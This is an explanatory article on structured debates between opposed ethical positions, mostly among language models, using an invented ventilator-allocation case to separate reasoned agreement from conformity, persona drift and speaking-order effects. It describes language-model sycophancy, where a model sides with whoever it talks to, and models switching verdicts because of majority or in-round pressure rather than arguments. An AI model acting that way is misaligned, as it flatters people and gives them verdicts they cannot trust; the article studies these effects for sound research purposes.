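# Structured debate between opposed ethical positions, and how to tell reasoned agreement from conformity

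## What moral disagreement and agreement consist of

In a structured debate between opposed ethical positions, parties with conflicting moral views exchange arguments under set rules, usually over several rounds, and then state their positions again. The parties may be people, as on an ethics committee or in a citizens' forum, but in most recent experiments they are language models, AI systems that learn from text and answer in text. They often finish closer together than they began, but this alone doesn't show whether they found one another's arguments good or went along with the larger side. Souma, Shibata and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of controversial contexts on opinion changes through discussion*, hold that a change of opinion in a group is neither desirable nor undesirable in itself, and that what matters is whether it came from thoughtful deliberation or from conformity.

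Anyone judging such a debate therefore needs to know what the parties disagreed about at the start, what kind of agreement they reached, and what brought it about.

### The ventilator case

An invented case will serve as the example throughout. A hospital has one free ventilator and two patients who will die without it. Both have the same chance of surviving with it. If the treatment works, doctors expect the younger patient to live about 40 more years and the older about 10. Debater A would give the ventilator to the younger patient because that saves more years of life. Debater B thinks both patients have an equal claim to it and would draw lots.

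Here, a debater is a person or language model that states and defends a moral position and may revise it. A verdict is a debater's answer to the case at hand, such as "give it to the younger patient" or "draw lots". It doesn't include the debater's reasons.

Both verdicts have serious defenders. Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009), in *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*, set out the case for each. A lottery respects the equal moral status of the patients, works quickly, needs little information and resists corruption, but it does not account for how much each patient stands to gain. Saving the most life-years (one life-year is one year of life for one person) is appealing because living longer is valuable, but it does not account for how those years are distributed among people. They conclude that each principle is relevant but not enough alone.

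Official bodies disagree about a closely related rule, the "fair innings" idea that everyone should have the chance to live an average life span. According to *Systemising triage*, the Australian and New Zealand Intensive Care Society favours younger patients when clinical priority is similar. The Spanish Ministry of Health rejects the rule as a violation of equal human dignity.

### What the two may disagree about

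A and B may simply hold different beliefs about the facts, as people do in many moral disputes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) gives the example of people who disagree about the death penalty because they disagree about its effects. B might distrust the doctors' forecasts and prefer a lottery because it doesn't need them. In that case, better data could end the dispute. *Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care* reports a simulation of five ventilator protocols, using records of 3,707 adult admissions in a New York hospital system. With one bed for every two patients, ranking by age band saved about 29 lives and 3,400 life-years per thousand patients, while a New York protocol that ignored age saved about 13 lives and 416 life-years. B should reconsider if they assumed that ignoring age would lose few lives or life-years, but if they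 think the number of years saved is irrelevant, they can accept these figures and still favor a lottery.

They may also use a word differently. Suppose both say that the ventilator should go to the patient with the greater medical need. A means the patient who can gain more from treatment, which is the younger one. B means the patient who will be worse off without it, and in that sense their needs are equal, since both will die. Persad and colleagues object to the phrase "medical need" on similar grounds, because people use it as if clinical facts could settle who gets treatment, when every response to those facts involves a value judgement. If A and B drop the word and say what they mean, they may find that they agree, or they may find out what they actually disagree about.

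Some people seem to disagree only because they have different circumstances in mind. A may be thinking of a hospital with reliable forecasts and B of one without, and each might accept the other's verdict for the other's hospital. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example, in which societies with the same basic principles could reach opposite judgements about polygamy because they live under different conditions.

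Often, though, the dispute is about weight. A can grant that the patients have equal moral status, and B can grant that 40 years are better than 10, and they can still disagree about how much each consideration counts. *CORDA* (2026), a test of moral reasoning in language models, treats moral dilemmas in general as questions of how to rank valid principles when every option has a moral downside. *Beyond Individual Triage*, which concerns the distribution of ventilators between regions, argues for saving the most lives but acknowledges that people can reasonably disagree about exactly how much weight this should get.

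Changing the numbers is an easy way to find out whether the debaters disagree about how much weight to give each value. Persad and colleagues think it wrong to choose at random between someone who can gain 40 years and someone who can gain 4 months. If B agrees, and A would accept a lottery between 40 years and 39, then both debaters recognise both values and differ over how large the gap must be to rule out a lottery. If B would draw lots however large the gap, B disagrees with A about a basic principle.

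Philosophers sort such principles into frameworks, three of which recur in these debates. Consequentialists judge a choice by what it brings about; utilitarians, the best-known group, count only welfare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) explains that deontologists judge a choice by whether it conforms to a moral norm, and that most hold that some choices are wrong however good their effects. In T. M. Scanlon's version of contractualism, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that no one could reasonably reject as a basis for general agreement. The encyclopedia's *Contractualism* stresses that Scanlon compares objections one person at a time, so many small complaints cannot add up to outweigh one grave complaint.

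A sounds like a consequentialist and B like a deontologist, but people who share a framework can reach different verdicts. Some consequentialists think the distribution of benefits affects how good an outcome is, so they could favour drawing lots. A contractualist could think the younger patient has the stronger objection because they stand to lose more years, or that the objections are equal because each patient stands to lose everything. An organiser who knows only that a debater is a consequentialist therefore can't tell how the debater would allocate the ventilator.

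Better information and clearer thinking may not remove every moral disagreement. Philosophers call a disagreement "radical" if it would persist even in ideal circumstances. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how common radical disagreement is, partly because philosophers dispute what counts as a failure of reasoning. For instance, many regard the influence of emotion as a distortion, while others think emotion is useful in moral judgement. If A and B still disagree after a careful debate, the debate has not necessarily failed.

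### What "agreement" can mean

People use the word for at least five different things.

| What the debaters share | In the ventilator case | What may still divide them |
|---|---|---|
| A verdict | Both would treat the younger patient | A wants to save the most years; B has come to think that the older patient has already had a fair innings |
| Reasons | Both think the patients equally deserving | B draws lots; A thinks a doctor should simply choose |
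| A framework | Both are consequentialists | B counts equal chances as part of a good outcome; A does not |
| A compromise | Both sign a plan for a weighted lottery | Each still prefers the original rule |
| A procedure | Both will abide by the ethics committee's ruling | Each still has a different view of what the committee should decide |

Ordinary people readily share reasons without sharing a verdict. *Lottery or Triage?* (Thomas, Roope and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which Dutch university students considered a single hospital bed and two patients who would die without treatment. Most students said that the patients were equally deserving, which is B's reason, but only 17% chose to flip a coin.

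The text of a compromise does not show what its signatories think of it. Suppose A and B settle on a lottery that gives the younger patient an 80% chance and the older patient 20%, in proportion to the years each could gain. If the treatment works, A's rule yields 40 years of life, an even lottery yields 25 on average, and the weighted lottery yields 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 10 = 34. A has given up 6 expected years, and B has given up equal chances while keeping some chance for the older patient, but neither has changed their mind about what would be best.

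Other people might sign the same plan because they think it right. Persad and colleagues defend combinations of principles on their merits, and Pennsylvania endorsed a weighted lottery for scarce COVID-19 drugs. Contractarianism and the later theory of contractualism differ in a similar way. In contractarianism, self-interested parties bargain for as much as they can get, while contractualists look for terms that each party can justify to the others. To learn which has happened, the organiser has to ask each debater to compare the joint plan with their original verdict.

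Accepting a procedure is different again. Thomas and colleagues asked 15,380 people in 14 countries about a clinic with 500 vaccine doses for 1,000 nurses. Half rated how appropriate a lottery would be, on a scale from 0 to 100, and half rated selection by a committee of expert physicians. The lottery averaged 37 and the committee 61. Respondents didn't know which nurses would get the vaccine, so they were judging the method rather than a particular result. In the ventilator case, accepting a procedure is easy to mistake for agreeing with B, because drawing lots is both B's verdict and a common way to break a deadlock. If A says "fine, let's draw lots" to end the meeting, A has accepted a procedure but conceded nothing to B's view of equal claims.

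Souma and colleagues measured how favourably group members rate their group's decision, which is close to acceptance. They put 128 Japanese students into groups of four to decide on the disposal of contaminated soil from Fukushima, and told some groups to refute opposing opinions and others to think through the pros and cons together. The instructions made no significant difference to how opinions changed, but the groups told to think together rated their decisions more highly.

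### Reasoned agreement, pressure and conformity

Reasoned agreement is agreement caused by the content of the arguments exchanged. If B wanted to draw lots only because forecasts are unreliable, and B adopts A's verdict because A shows that the forecasts for these two patients are unusually reliable, their agreement is reasoned. Reasoned agreement can still be mistaken, because a clever but bad argument can persuade a debater.

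Convergence pressure is any influence toward agreement that does not depend on the content of an argument, such as a lopsided majority or an instruction to reach consensus by the end of the debate. It can lead to conformity, which is adopting a verdict because others hold it. *Compliance and Conformity* reserves "compliance" for conforming behaviour that aims to gain rewards or avoid punishment, and a person can comply without believing the verdict.

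Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to side with whoever it is talking to, regardless of the merits. It does not require a majority. A sycophantic model endorses life-years when a supporter of A asks and drawing lots when a supporter of B asks. Two other tendencies can mislead a judge of the debate. Inertia is a debater's tendency to repeat its earlier verdict, which can hide the effect of a good argument. Reconsideration instability is a debater's tendency to change its verdict when it is merely asked again, without seeing what the others said. These changes can look like the effect of a good argument.

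In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), the social psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished two kinds of influence, and most later work on conformity uses their distinction. Informational influence is influence to accept what one learns from another person "as evidence about reality". Normative influence is influence to conform with another's positive expectations, which bring good feeling when one meets them and alienation when one does not.

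Suppose three colleagues favour the younger patient and B joins them. If B joins because the colleagues have worked in intensive care for years and have probably noticed something B missed, the influence is informational. If B joins because votes are cast by name and B dreads being the awkward one, the influence is normative. Deutsch and Gerard observe that the two commonly occur together.

Conformity is not necessarily an error, because other people's judgements are evidence. Deutsch and Gerard compared them to readings from a measuring instrument. If someone judges which of two lines is longer and an instrument she has always found accurate gives the opposite answer, she would be foolish to ignore it, and nobody would accuse her of giving in to social pressure. A competent peer who has judged independently deserves some of the same trust. Deutsch and Gerard also supposed, but did not test,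 that people will not trust others' judgements above their own when they see that the others are just as uncertain. They warned that consensus is likely to be "an empty achievement" unless a group encourages its members to express independent judgements.

So B can reasonably follow experienced colleagues without reaching reasoned agreement with them. B has adopted their verdict but none of their arguments, and could not defend the verdict against a new objection.

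If moral convictions are beliefs that can be true or false, a competent peer's verdict can be evidence about which of them are true. Non-cognitivists hold that moral convictions are attitudes, such as desires, rather than beliefs, so two people who disagree morally want conflicting things. On that view, it is much less clear what a peer's verdict would be evidence of.

### How language models debate

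A language model receives the other debaters' answers only as text in its input. To run a debate, an organiser sends each model the case, collects a verdict and usually some reasons, and then copies the other debaters' answers into the next message. A round is one cycle in which every debater answers once. The organiser may give a model a persona (a role or moral outlook to adopt) so that several copies of one model can argue against each other. Some designs add a mediator, a person or model that drafts proposals for the debaters but does not argue a side.

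The organiser also decides how much each debater sees. Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, told a model that it was one of 20 people voting on which fruit to display in a room. In one version, its private preference was an apple, while the people it had asked preferred a banana. The model saw their preferences but not their reasons, which is called stance-only exposure. To add normative influence, the researchers told the model that everyone would see its vote under its name. To add informational influence, they told it that the others had already seen the room, including the wall colour and the lighting. A model that switches to the banana gives the same output in both conditions, so the influence cannot be identified from the vote alone. The researchers also assigned the model its "private preference", and a model may give up such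 a preference more easily than a position it has argued for.

### Why there is no answer key

When models debate a mathematics problem, the organiser can check their result against the correct answer, which normally comes from a benchmark (a standard set of test problems). If the debaters agree on a wrong number, their agreement has no value, however they reached it.

Moral dilemmas rarely allow this check. *MoReBench* (2025), a benchmark of 1,000 moral scenarios, assumes that a dilemma can have several defensible conclusions and grades the reasoning against criteria written by experts in moral philosophy. To test whether the criteria favoured one side, the researchers had experts write strong arguments for opposite conclusions on 30 cases. The two sets averaged 0.53 and 0.55, a difference that was not statistically significant. This is good evidence that the grading is even-handed, but it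 leaves open whether both conclusions are equally right. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) reanalyses the benchmark and disputes some of its negative findings about the models, but it keeps the same premise and recommends tests that allow more than one reasonable path through a case.

A few moral tests do have an answer key. *Bad company corrupts good morals* (2026) describes one, the Moral Scenarios part of MMLU, a broad examination for language models. It measures accuracy, which makes sense where the right answer is not in serious dispute. The right answer in the ventilator case is seriously disputed among both ethicists and health authorities, so a judge of A and B's debate has to work from the record of what each of them thought at the start, what each one saw, and when each verdict changed.

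## Choosing the debaters and recording where they start

To stage the ventilator debate, the organiser needs one debater who would treat the younger patient and one who would draw lots. The organiser can recruit people who hold these views, tell a language model to adopt each view, or ask several different models for their own verdicts and pick two that disagree. This choice limits what a later agreement can show, because a debater that never held the view it argued for may give it up without being persuaded by an argument.

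### People who hold the view

A person who thinks both patients have an equal claim already held that view before the debate. The organiser can ask why and check a month later whether the view has lasted. But people are slow and expensive to bring together, and they can't repeat a debate as if it were new to them. They also care what the others in the room think of them, which exposes them to normative influence.

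Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues (2019), in *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates*, ran an unusually large test with the audiences of a TEDx event in Buenos Aires and a TED conference in Vancouver. They analysed 1,096 groups of three from Buenos Aires and 194 from Vancouver. Each person first rated privately, from 0 to 10, how acceptable the action in each scenario was and how confident they felt. In one scenario, parents smother their crying baby so that soldiers won't find the rest of the family. The groups then had two minutes per scenario to agree on a shared rating, or to write an X if they couldn't. The researchers told them that agreeing brought no advantage. In Buenos Aires, everyone then gave a second private rating.

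Between 34% and 56% of participants, depending on the scenario, began at 0 or 10. Even so, about 73% of the Buenos Aires discussions ended in consensus, judging by the sample sizes in one of the statistical tests. A shared number can be a compromise, so the private ratings are more informative. After discussion, 45.5% of participants at the extremes changed their rating. In a control group of 98 students who rated the scenarios twice, with a quiz about city populations in between, 12.8% changed theirs. The students were younger than the TEDx audience, but the gap is large enough to suggest that discussion made a difference.

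Groups agreed more often when their ratings started close together, when the members at the extremes were unsure, and when the member in the middle was confident. Navajas and colleagues call people with moderate views and high confidence "confident grays". Of the people who rated an action exactly 5, 29.4% put their confidence at 8 or higher, so confident grays are not rare. The middle member's rating also influenced the group's number most, and its influence was greater when that member was confident. In groups that reached consensus, the final private rating of a member at one extreme partly reflected the starting rating of the member at the other extreme. This did not happen in groups that failed to agree.

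The researchers conclude that the middle member mediates between the other two. They inferred this from the ratings rather than from what people said. They also did not control who was confident, so confident moderates may have differed in other ways, such as how much they knew about the issue. The middle member is not always moderate, either. In a group that starts at 0, 9 and 10, the middle view is 9, and the group's average becomes more extreme if the others move toward it. Across all the debates, 42.5% moved the group's average toward the middle of the scale and 41.1% moved it away.

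In the ventilator debate, a third debater who firmly supports a weighted lottery would probably make agreement more likely. That may help an ethics committee that has to reach a decision. But if the organiser wants to know whether A's arguments can persuade B, the third debater makes the result harder to interpret.

### Models told to adopt a view

According to *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a survey of the field, a persona can include a background, a personality and a stance (a position assigned in advance). Telling a debater to defend drawing lots guarantees a disagreement, but the organiser has then chosen the debater's verdict. A debater told to reason as a Kantian can reach its own verdict, which the organiser has to ask for.

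Zohny (2025), in *Simulating Ethics*, took the second course with ADEPT, a program that runs debates between personas on medical dilemmas. Each persona had a written profile with a core principle, questions it would typically ask, criteria for deciding, a style of argument and moves it must avoid. All of them ran on one model, OpenAI's o3. In the test case, an English hospital system expected 58 patients who needed ventilators and had 32 machines. The panel had to choose one of four rules:

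- Reallocation: treat the patients most likely to survive, reassess every 48 hours, and move ventilators away from patients who get worse.
- Tie-break lottery: rank patients by prognosis and hold a lottery only if patients tie for the last ventilator, with an extra ticket for people from deprived areas and front-line health staff.
- Single allocation: allocate once by prognosis and never take a ventilator away to give it to someone else.
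- Essential workers: as for reallocation, but with extra points for essential workers.

Zohny ran the debate with two panels of six, with four personas on both panels. Each persona wrote an opening statement and a rebuttal, then voted in secret.

| Persona | Vote on the first panel | Vote on the second panel |
|---|---|---|
| Disability-rights advocate | Tie-break lottery | Tie-break lottery |
| Intensive-care nurse | Reallocation | Tie-break lottery |
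| Consequentialist | Reallocation | Tie-break lottery |
| Virtue ethicist | Tie-break lottery | Single allocation |
| Catholic bioethicist | Tie-break lottery | Absent |
| Care ethicist | Tie-break lottery | Absent |
| Deontologist | Absent | Single allocation |
| Legal arbiter | Absent | Tie-break lottery |

The tie-break lottery won 4–2 both times, but with different supporters. Three of the four personas that sat on both panels changed their votes (Zohny's abstract counts four, but the vote tables show three). The consequentialist first calculated that reallocation would save six to nine more people than a fixed allocation. On the second panel, which included a legal arbiter, it put figures on lost public trust, lawsuits and staff leaving, and found the lottery better. Zohny points out that nothing explains where those figures came from.

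We can't tell whether the new members changed the others' minds, because Zohny ran each panel only once, with a setting that makes the model's answers vary from run to run, and took no vote before the debate. On the second panel, the nurse might have voted for the lottery regardless of who else was there. The wording of the options is also a problem. Several personas supported the tie-break lottery because they thought it ruled out taking ventilators away from patients, but the text of that option doesn't mention withdrawal.

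Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, recorded verdicts before the debates. They created 500 personas that varied in age, gender, country, social class, political ideology and personality, and used them with four models. The cases were 131 relationship disputes from Reddit on which human judges had split evenly. Each persona rated who was more to blame, from 1 (the person who posted the story) to 5 (the others). The researchers then paired personas that disagreed and let them argue for up to five rounds, stopping when their ratings matched.

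Political ideology and personality affected the ratings most. Libertarian personas reached agreement more often than authoritarian ones, and personas low in openness or agreeableness reached it less often. Part of this comes from the prompts, in which the researchers told the low-openness personas that they "don't have a lot of intellect" and don't like to be challenged, and told the low-agreeableness ones that they were arrogant and distrustful. The high-openness description also called the persona's views liberal, so it mixed personality with politics. If an organiser describes a debater as stubborn in the prompt, the organiser can't treat that debater's refusal to change position as evidence about its argument.

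### How personas drift

A model may not keep its persona for the whole debate. Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney (2024), in *Conformity, Confabulation, and Impersonation*, gave early evidence of this with GPT-3.5-Turbo. They assigned each copy of the model a nationality, privately asked it a question about international relations, and removed copies whose answers didn't fit survey data from that country. Groups of five then debated, and each copy answered again in private.

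In 3.12% of debate messages, a persona spoke as a different nationality. In one debate about Ukraine joining the European Union, the Spanish persona began its argument "As the French agent". About 16% of the final private answers matched neither the persona's first answer nor anything in the debate. Both problems were rarer when the researchers asked the groups to collaborate than when they asked them to debate, even though the debate instructions told the personas to stand firm.

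The private answers also show why a change of verdict is weak evidence of persuasion. In groups that split four to one, 53% of the lone dissenters later changed their answer, but so did 46% of the majority members, which makes the dissenters' changes weak evidence of majority pressure too. Even in groups where all five members had agreed at the start, 29% changed their answer, with no opposing verdict in the group to persuade them.

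The problem has persisted since GPT-3.5. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) confirmed before its debates that the models could play their assigned political personas, but the models' attitudes still shifted once the debates began. The most recent test, *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026), used six models, including GPT-6-sol. It put personas of Korean citizens into groups of six, with three on each side of a policy question, for three rounds. Between 35% and 50% changed sides in the private votes. When each persona could see only its own earlier turns, the groups ended with nearly the same split in five of the six models.

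Jang and colleagues also found that restating a persona's starting position in one line reduced the drift. About half the personas switched when nothing in the debate stated their starting position, and far fewer did with the reminder, in every model. The reminder may only replace drift with inertia, though. The switching returned when the researchers removed a persona's own turns from the text it saw before a private vote, so the steadiness depended on the model rereading its own words. If possible, an organiser should run the debate with and without the reminder. If a persona changes position only without it, the change may be drift, and the persona's stability with the reminder is little evidence that the position is strong.

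### Why copies of one model are not independent

Researchers often run all the personas on one model, as Zohny did. The copies share their training and parameters and differ only in the text they receive, to which each persona adds a paragraph. If that paragraph doesn't settle a question, such as how much ten extra years of life should count against an equal chance, the model fills in the answer for both sides from the same training and parameters. This is like having one lawyer write the briefs for both parties. Even if the briefs are excellent, recommending the same settlement in both doesn't mean the parties have agreed to it.

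The model's own leaning also persists when it is given a persona. In three of the four models that Liu and colleagues tested, every group of personas on average put more of the blame on the person who posted the story, as the model did with no persona, though the amount of blame varied. Telling GPT-4o that it was one of the people in the dispute did change which side it blamed more. Its average rating was 2.72 as an outside observer, 3.30 as the poster and 1.82 as the poster's opponent. So a model told that it is the older patient's daughter may oppose A more firmly than one told that it is a deontologist, but it will be arguing as an interested party.

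Debate can strengthen a model's existing leaning. *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (2024) staged political discussions among a Republican persona, a Democratic persona and a copy of the model with no political persona. When the copy without a persona leaned toward one party, the other party's persona tended to move toward that side. When it had no clear leaning, the two partisans moved toward the middle. The personas moved toward the model's own bias even when the copy without a persona took no part. In the experiments by Jang and colleagues, groups that started unanimous on one side, evenly split, or unanimous on the other side finished close together on six of seven questions. Zohny suspects that a similar bias explains the tie-break lottery's two wins, since o3 may simply favour options that seem fair and uncontroversial.

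The remedy is to ask the model for its verdict before the debate, without a persona. Suppose it chooses to treat the younger patient in 18 of 20 separate conversations. If the copy playing B then switches to A's verdict, it may only have returned to the model's default answer. If the copy playing A switches to drawing lots, the default can't explain the change, so the arguments are worth examining more closely.

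Copies are still useful for collecting arguments. The personas in the study by Jang and colleagues nearly doubled the number of distinct reasons they gave over the course of a debate, and most gave reasons for both sides. They were much worse at representing people. On eight policy questions, the share of personas that chose a given answer differed from the share in Korean surveys by an average of 29 percentage points across demographic groups. Giving each persona a full life story instead of four demographic facts did not improve the match. An ethics committee can use a persona called "disability-rights advocate" to find an objection it has missed, but not to learn what disabled people think.

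### Different models that already disagree

The organiser can avoid assigning roles by asking several models from different developers for their verdicts and choosing two that disagree. Neither model then has to argue against its own verdict, and their training differs at least in part. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) compared mixed groups with groups of identical models on 50 political and social questions. When instructed to challenge each other, debaters in mixed pairs reported leaning toward disagreement in 43.7% of replies, compared with 12.0% in same-model pairs.

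More open disagreement did not lead to more changes of mind. In every type of group, over 90% of final answers matched the initial ones. The personas in the study by Jang and colleagues were far less stable, and the difference may be due to the procedures. Qian kept everyone's initial answers in view throughout, which probably served as a reminder of the starting position.

The main difficulty is finding models that disagree. Models from different companies can lean the same way, as three of the four did on the Reddit disputes, and there may be no available model that would draw lots for the ventilator. A mixed pair may also differ in ability, so that one gives way because the other argues more fluently. Even models from different developers can make the same mistakes if they learned from similar text, which makes their agreement weaker evidence.

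For a decision that affects real people, the organiser should use people who hold the views, and can use personas beforehand to prepare the arguments. For an experiment on models, it is better to use two models that disagree without being instructed to, if they exist. Copies of one model with assigned roles are acceptable if the organiser also reports the model's verdict without a persona.

### The starting record

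The organiser should question each debater separately and record the answers before the debaters learn who else is taking part. Baltaji and colleagues found that the persona chosen to speak first often changed its answer after seeing only the identities of the others, before anyone had spoken.

The record for B might look like this:

| Item | B's entry |
|---|---|
| Verdict | Draw lots |
| Confidence, 0 to 10 | 7 |
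| Main reason | Each patient stands to lose everything, so neither has the stronger claim |
| Supporting reason | Doctors' forecasts of remaining years are often wrong |
| Would change B's mind | A gap as wide as 40 years against 4 months |
| Would not be enough | Better forecasts alone |

To get each debater's verdict, the organiser gives them all the same written case and options and asks them to restate each option in their own words. This would have exposed the confusion about withdrawal in the ADEPT debates. The organiser should also vary the order of the options, because order alone can affect a model's answer. When Liu and colleagues reversed the order, the average rating given by one model, LLaMA-4-Maverick, rose from 2.71 (blaming the poster) to 3.05 (neutral).

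Debaters should rate their confidence separately from their verdict, because someone can hold a moderate view firmly. A model's confidence is harder to interpret than a person's. Liu and colleagues found that the probability a model assigned to its chosen rating rose from roughly 75% before the debate to 99% at the end, whether or not the rating had changed. High confidence after a debate is therefore poor evidence that the arguments were good.

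The judge will rely most on the debaters' reasons and their conditions for changing their minds. Suppose A shows that the forecasts for these two patients are very reliable, and B switches to A's verdict. B wrote beforehand that better forecasts would not be enough, so the judge should ask what else changed their mind. B may have a good answer, because people can't foresee every argument that will persuade them. If B doesn't, the change looks more like conformity.

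If the debaters are models, the organiser should also put the question to each one several times, in a new conversation each time, with the same persona if it has one. A model that answers "draw lots" in six conversations out of ten does not have a settled verdict to defend, so a later switch would mean little. Ten identical answers are better evidence of a settled verdict but not proof, because a model that gives an answer 74% of the time will give it ten times in a row in about one in 20 sets of ten (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). The organiser should keep all the answers, not just the most common one, because models also change some verdicts when merely asked again, and the judge will need to know how often.

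### Stating the other side's case

Before the debate, each debater should be able to state the other's case in a form the other accepts. A writes a short account of why someone would draw lots, and B marks what is wrong or missing. A revises it until B accepts it, with a limit of perhaps three attempts, and then they swap. If A writes that B wants a lottery because forecasts are unreliable, B can answer that this is only a supporting reason and that the patients' equal claims matter more. Without this correction, A might spend the whole debate defending the forecasts.

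With people, the exchange often shows whether the two disagree about facts, the meaning of words, or how much weight to give each consideration. With models, B may accept A's summary only out of sycophancy. The organiser can test for this by also showing B a summary with a deliberate error, such as one that leaves out the equal claims. If B accepts that too, its approval of A's summary is no evidence that the summary is accurate, and someone outside the debate should compare the summary with B's starting record instead. Copies of one model will pass the exercise easily because the same model produces both cases, so their passing is weak evidence that debaters with opposed views have understood each other.

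Stating the other side's case can change a debater's mind, so the organiser should ask for each verdict again, in private, after this exercise and before the first round.

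## Choosing who speaks when and who sees what

Now that A and B have stated each other's case and their verdicts are on record, the organiser sets the rules for exchanging arguments, each of which can affect who gives way. Both debaters can write an answer before either sees the other's, or A can speak first and B can reply. The organiser also chooses how much of the earlier discussion each debater sees, how many rounds to run, and whether the debate ends with a vote or only when everyone agrees.

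### Answering together or in turn

Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, compared debates in which models answered simultaneously with debates in which they answered in turn. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debated 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The study used the posts on which commenters disagreed most. Each answer gave one of five verdicts (the poster is to blame, the other party is, both are, neither is, or there isn't enough information) and up to two paragraphs of explanation. The instructions told the models to prioritize the correct verdict and not to switch merely for the sake of consensus. A debate stopped as soon as the verdicts matched, or after four rounds.

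In the simultaneous debates, two models answered in the first round without seeing each other's answers. If they disagreed, each read the other's verdict and explanation, and both answered again.

| Pair | Same verdict in round 1 | No agreement after round 4 | Changed its first verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT-4.1 | 66.1% | 9.4% | Claude 28.2%, GPT-4.1 3.1% |
| Claude and Gemini | 53.0% | 11.5% | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% |
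| GPT-4.1 and Gemini | 53.6% | 17.4% | GPT-4.1 0.6%, Gemini 41.2% |

These are shares of all 1,000 dilemmas, and more than half of the debates ended before either model had responded to the other. Among the 464 dilemmas on which GPT-4.1 and Gemini started out disagreeing, Gemini changed its verdict in 412 and GPT-4.1 in six. GPT-4.1 also cleared the poster of blame in 79% to 85% of its first answers, compared with roughly 55% for Claude and 51% for Gemini. Because GPT-4.1 rarely changed its verdict, the agreed verdicts in its debates largely followed its pattern. If an organiser pairs a model that rarely changes its verdict with one that often does, the first model's starting verdict will usually win, and the result alone can't show whether its arguments were better.

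In the sequential debates, the second model read the first one's answer before giving its own verdict. Claude and GPT-4.1 agreed in the first round nearly 90% of the time when Claude spoke first, but only 40% of the time when GPT-4.1 did. Gemini, speaking second, agreed in the first round with either of the others in about 90% of dilemmas. So GPT-4.1 readily adopted Claude's verdict when it answered second, though it hardly ever changed a verdict it had already given. Claude and GPT-4.1 agreed on 66% of dilemmas when neither could see the other's answer, compared with 40% when Claude answered second, so reading GPT-4.1's answer first seems to have made Claude more likely to disagree with it.

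When all three models spoke in turn, nearly every debate ended in consensus, but the verdict depended on the speaking order. When GPT-4.1 spoke first and Claude third, the models cleared the poster in over 70% of dilemmas. That effect disappeared when Claude spoke second.

In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) tested whether a better answer can lose because of its place in the speaking order, which Reddit dilemmas can't show. They used 798 multiple-choice questions with known answers. Each group had one stronger model and two copies of a weaker one, which spoke in turn for four rounds and then decided by majority. On questions where the two sides started with different answers and one of those answers won, the stronger model's answer won 79.8% of the time if that model spoke first and 58.8% if it spoke last. The groups' accuracy was 68.8% when the stronger model spoke first and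 66.4% when it spoke last. Majority pressure may explain part of the difference, since a stronger model speaking last had already read answers from both copies of the weaker one. In a moral debate, the organiser usually can't correct for this by letting the stronger side go first, because nobody has established which side that is.

Simultaneous answers don't entirely remove the effect of order. The organiser still has to paste the other debaters' answers into each message in some order, and Xu and colleagues cite an experiment in which later answers had more influence. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes reversing the order in the second round as a simple correction.

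### Inertia and conformity as numbers

Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted an equation to their debates to separate a model's attachment to its own verdict from its response to other models' verdicts. For each verdict a model could give, the equation adds up a score:

score = θ + φ + α × (1 if the model gave this verdict last round, otherwise 0) + γ₁ × (times others gave it in earlier rounds) + γ₂ × (others who have already given it this round)

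- θ is the model's general preference for the verdict, such as GPT-4.1's for clearing the poster.
- φ is the pull of the particular dilemma toward the verdict, whichever model is answering.
- α is inertia, the extra weight a verdict gets because the model gave it last time.
- γ₁ is conformity to earlier rounds.
- γ₂ is conformity within the round. It plays no part in simultaneous debate, where nobody has answered yet.

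The chance of a verdict is *e* raised to its score, divided by the sum of the same quantity for all five verdicts. Adding γ to one score therefore multiplies the odds of that verdict by *e*^γ. The odds are the chance that the model gives the verdict divided by the chance that it doesn't. Put as multipliers of the odds, the estimates are:

| What has happened | GPT-4.1 | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
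| The model gave this verdict last round | 8.31 | 4.39 | 2.76 |
| Another model gave it in an earlier round | 1.30 | 1.47 | 0.99 |
| Another model gave it earlier in this round | 9.20 | 1.03 | 5.21 |

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of choosing some verdict, so the odds are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. If one earlier speaker in the same round chooses that verdict, GPT-4.1's odds rise to 0.25 × 9.20 = 2.3, which is a chance of 2.3/3.3, or about 70%. Claude's odds rise only to 0.25 × 1.03 = 0.26, so its chance stays near 20%.

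The equation also shows that timing alone can matter. In one hypothetical case, GPT-4.1 plays B and would lean toward neither verdict without the debate. In round 1, it chose to draw lots and A chose the younger patient. If both answer simultaneously in round 2, B's odds of switching are 1.30/8.31 = 0.16, a 14% chance. If A speaks first in round 2 and repeats its verdict, the odds are 9.20 times higher, which raises the chance to 59%. For Claude, the corresponding chances are 25% and 26%. These estimates come from Reddit disputes and won't be accurate for ventilators, but they show that an organiser could turn a likely disagreement into a likely agreement by changing only when A speaks.

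The effect sizes depend somewhat on the form of the equation. When the researchers allowed for similarity among answers within a debate, GPT-4.1's same-round multiplier fell from about 9 to about 6, which would lower the 70% in the first example to 61%. The differences between the models largely remained. Other models behave differently. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, was about as inert as GPT-4.1, but its odds of choosing a verdict roughly halved when an earlier speaker had chosen it.

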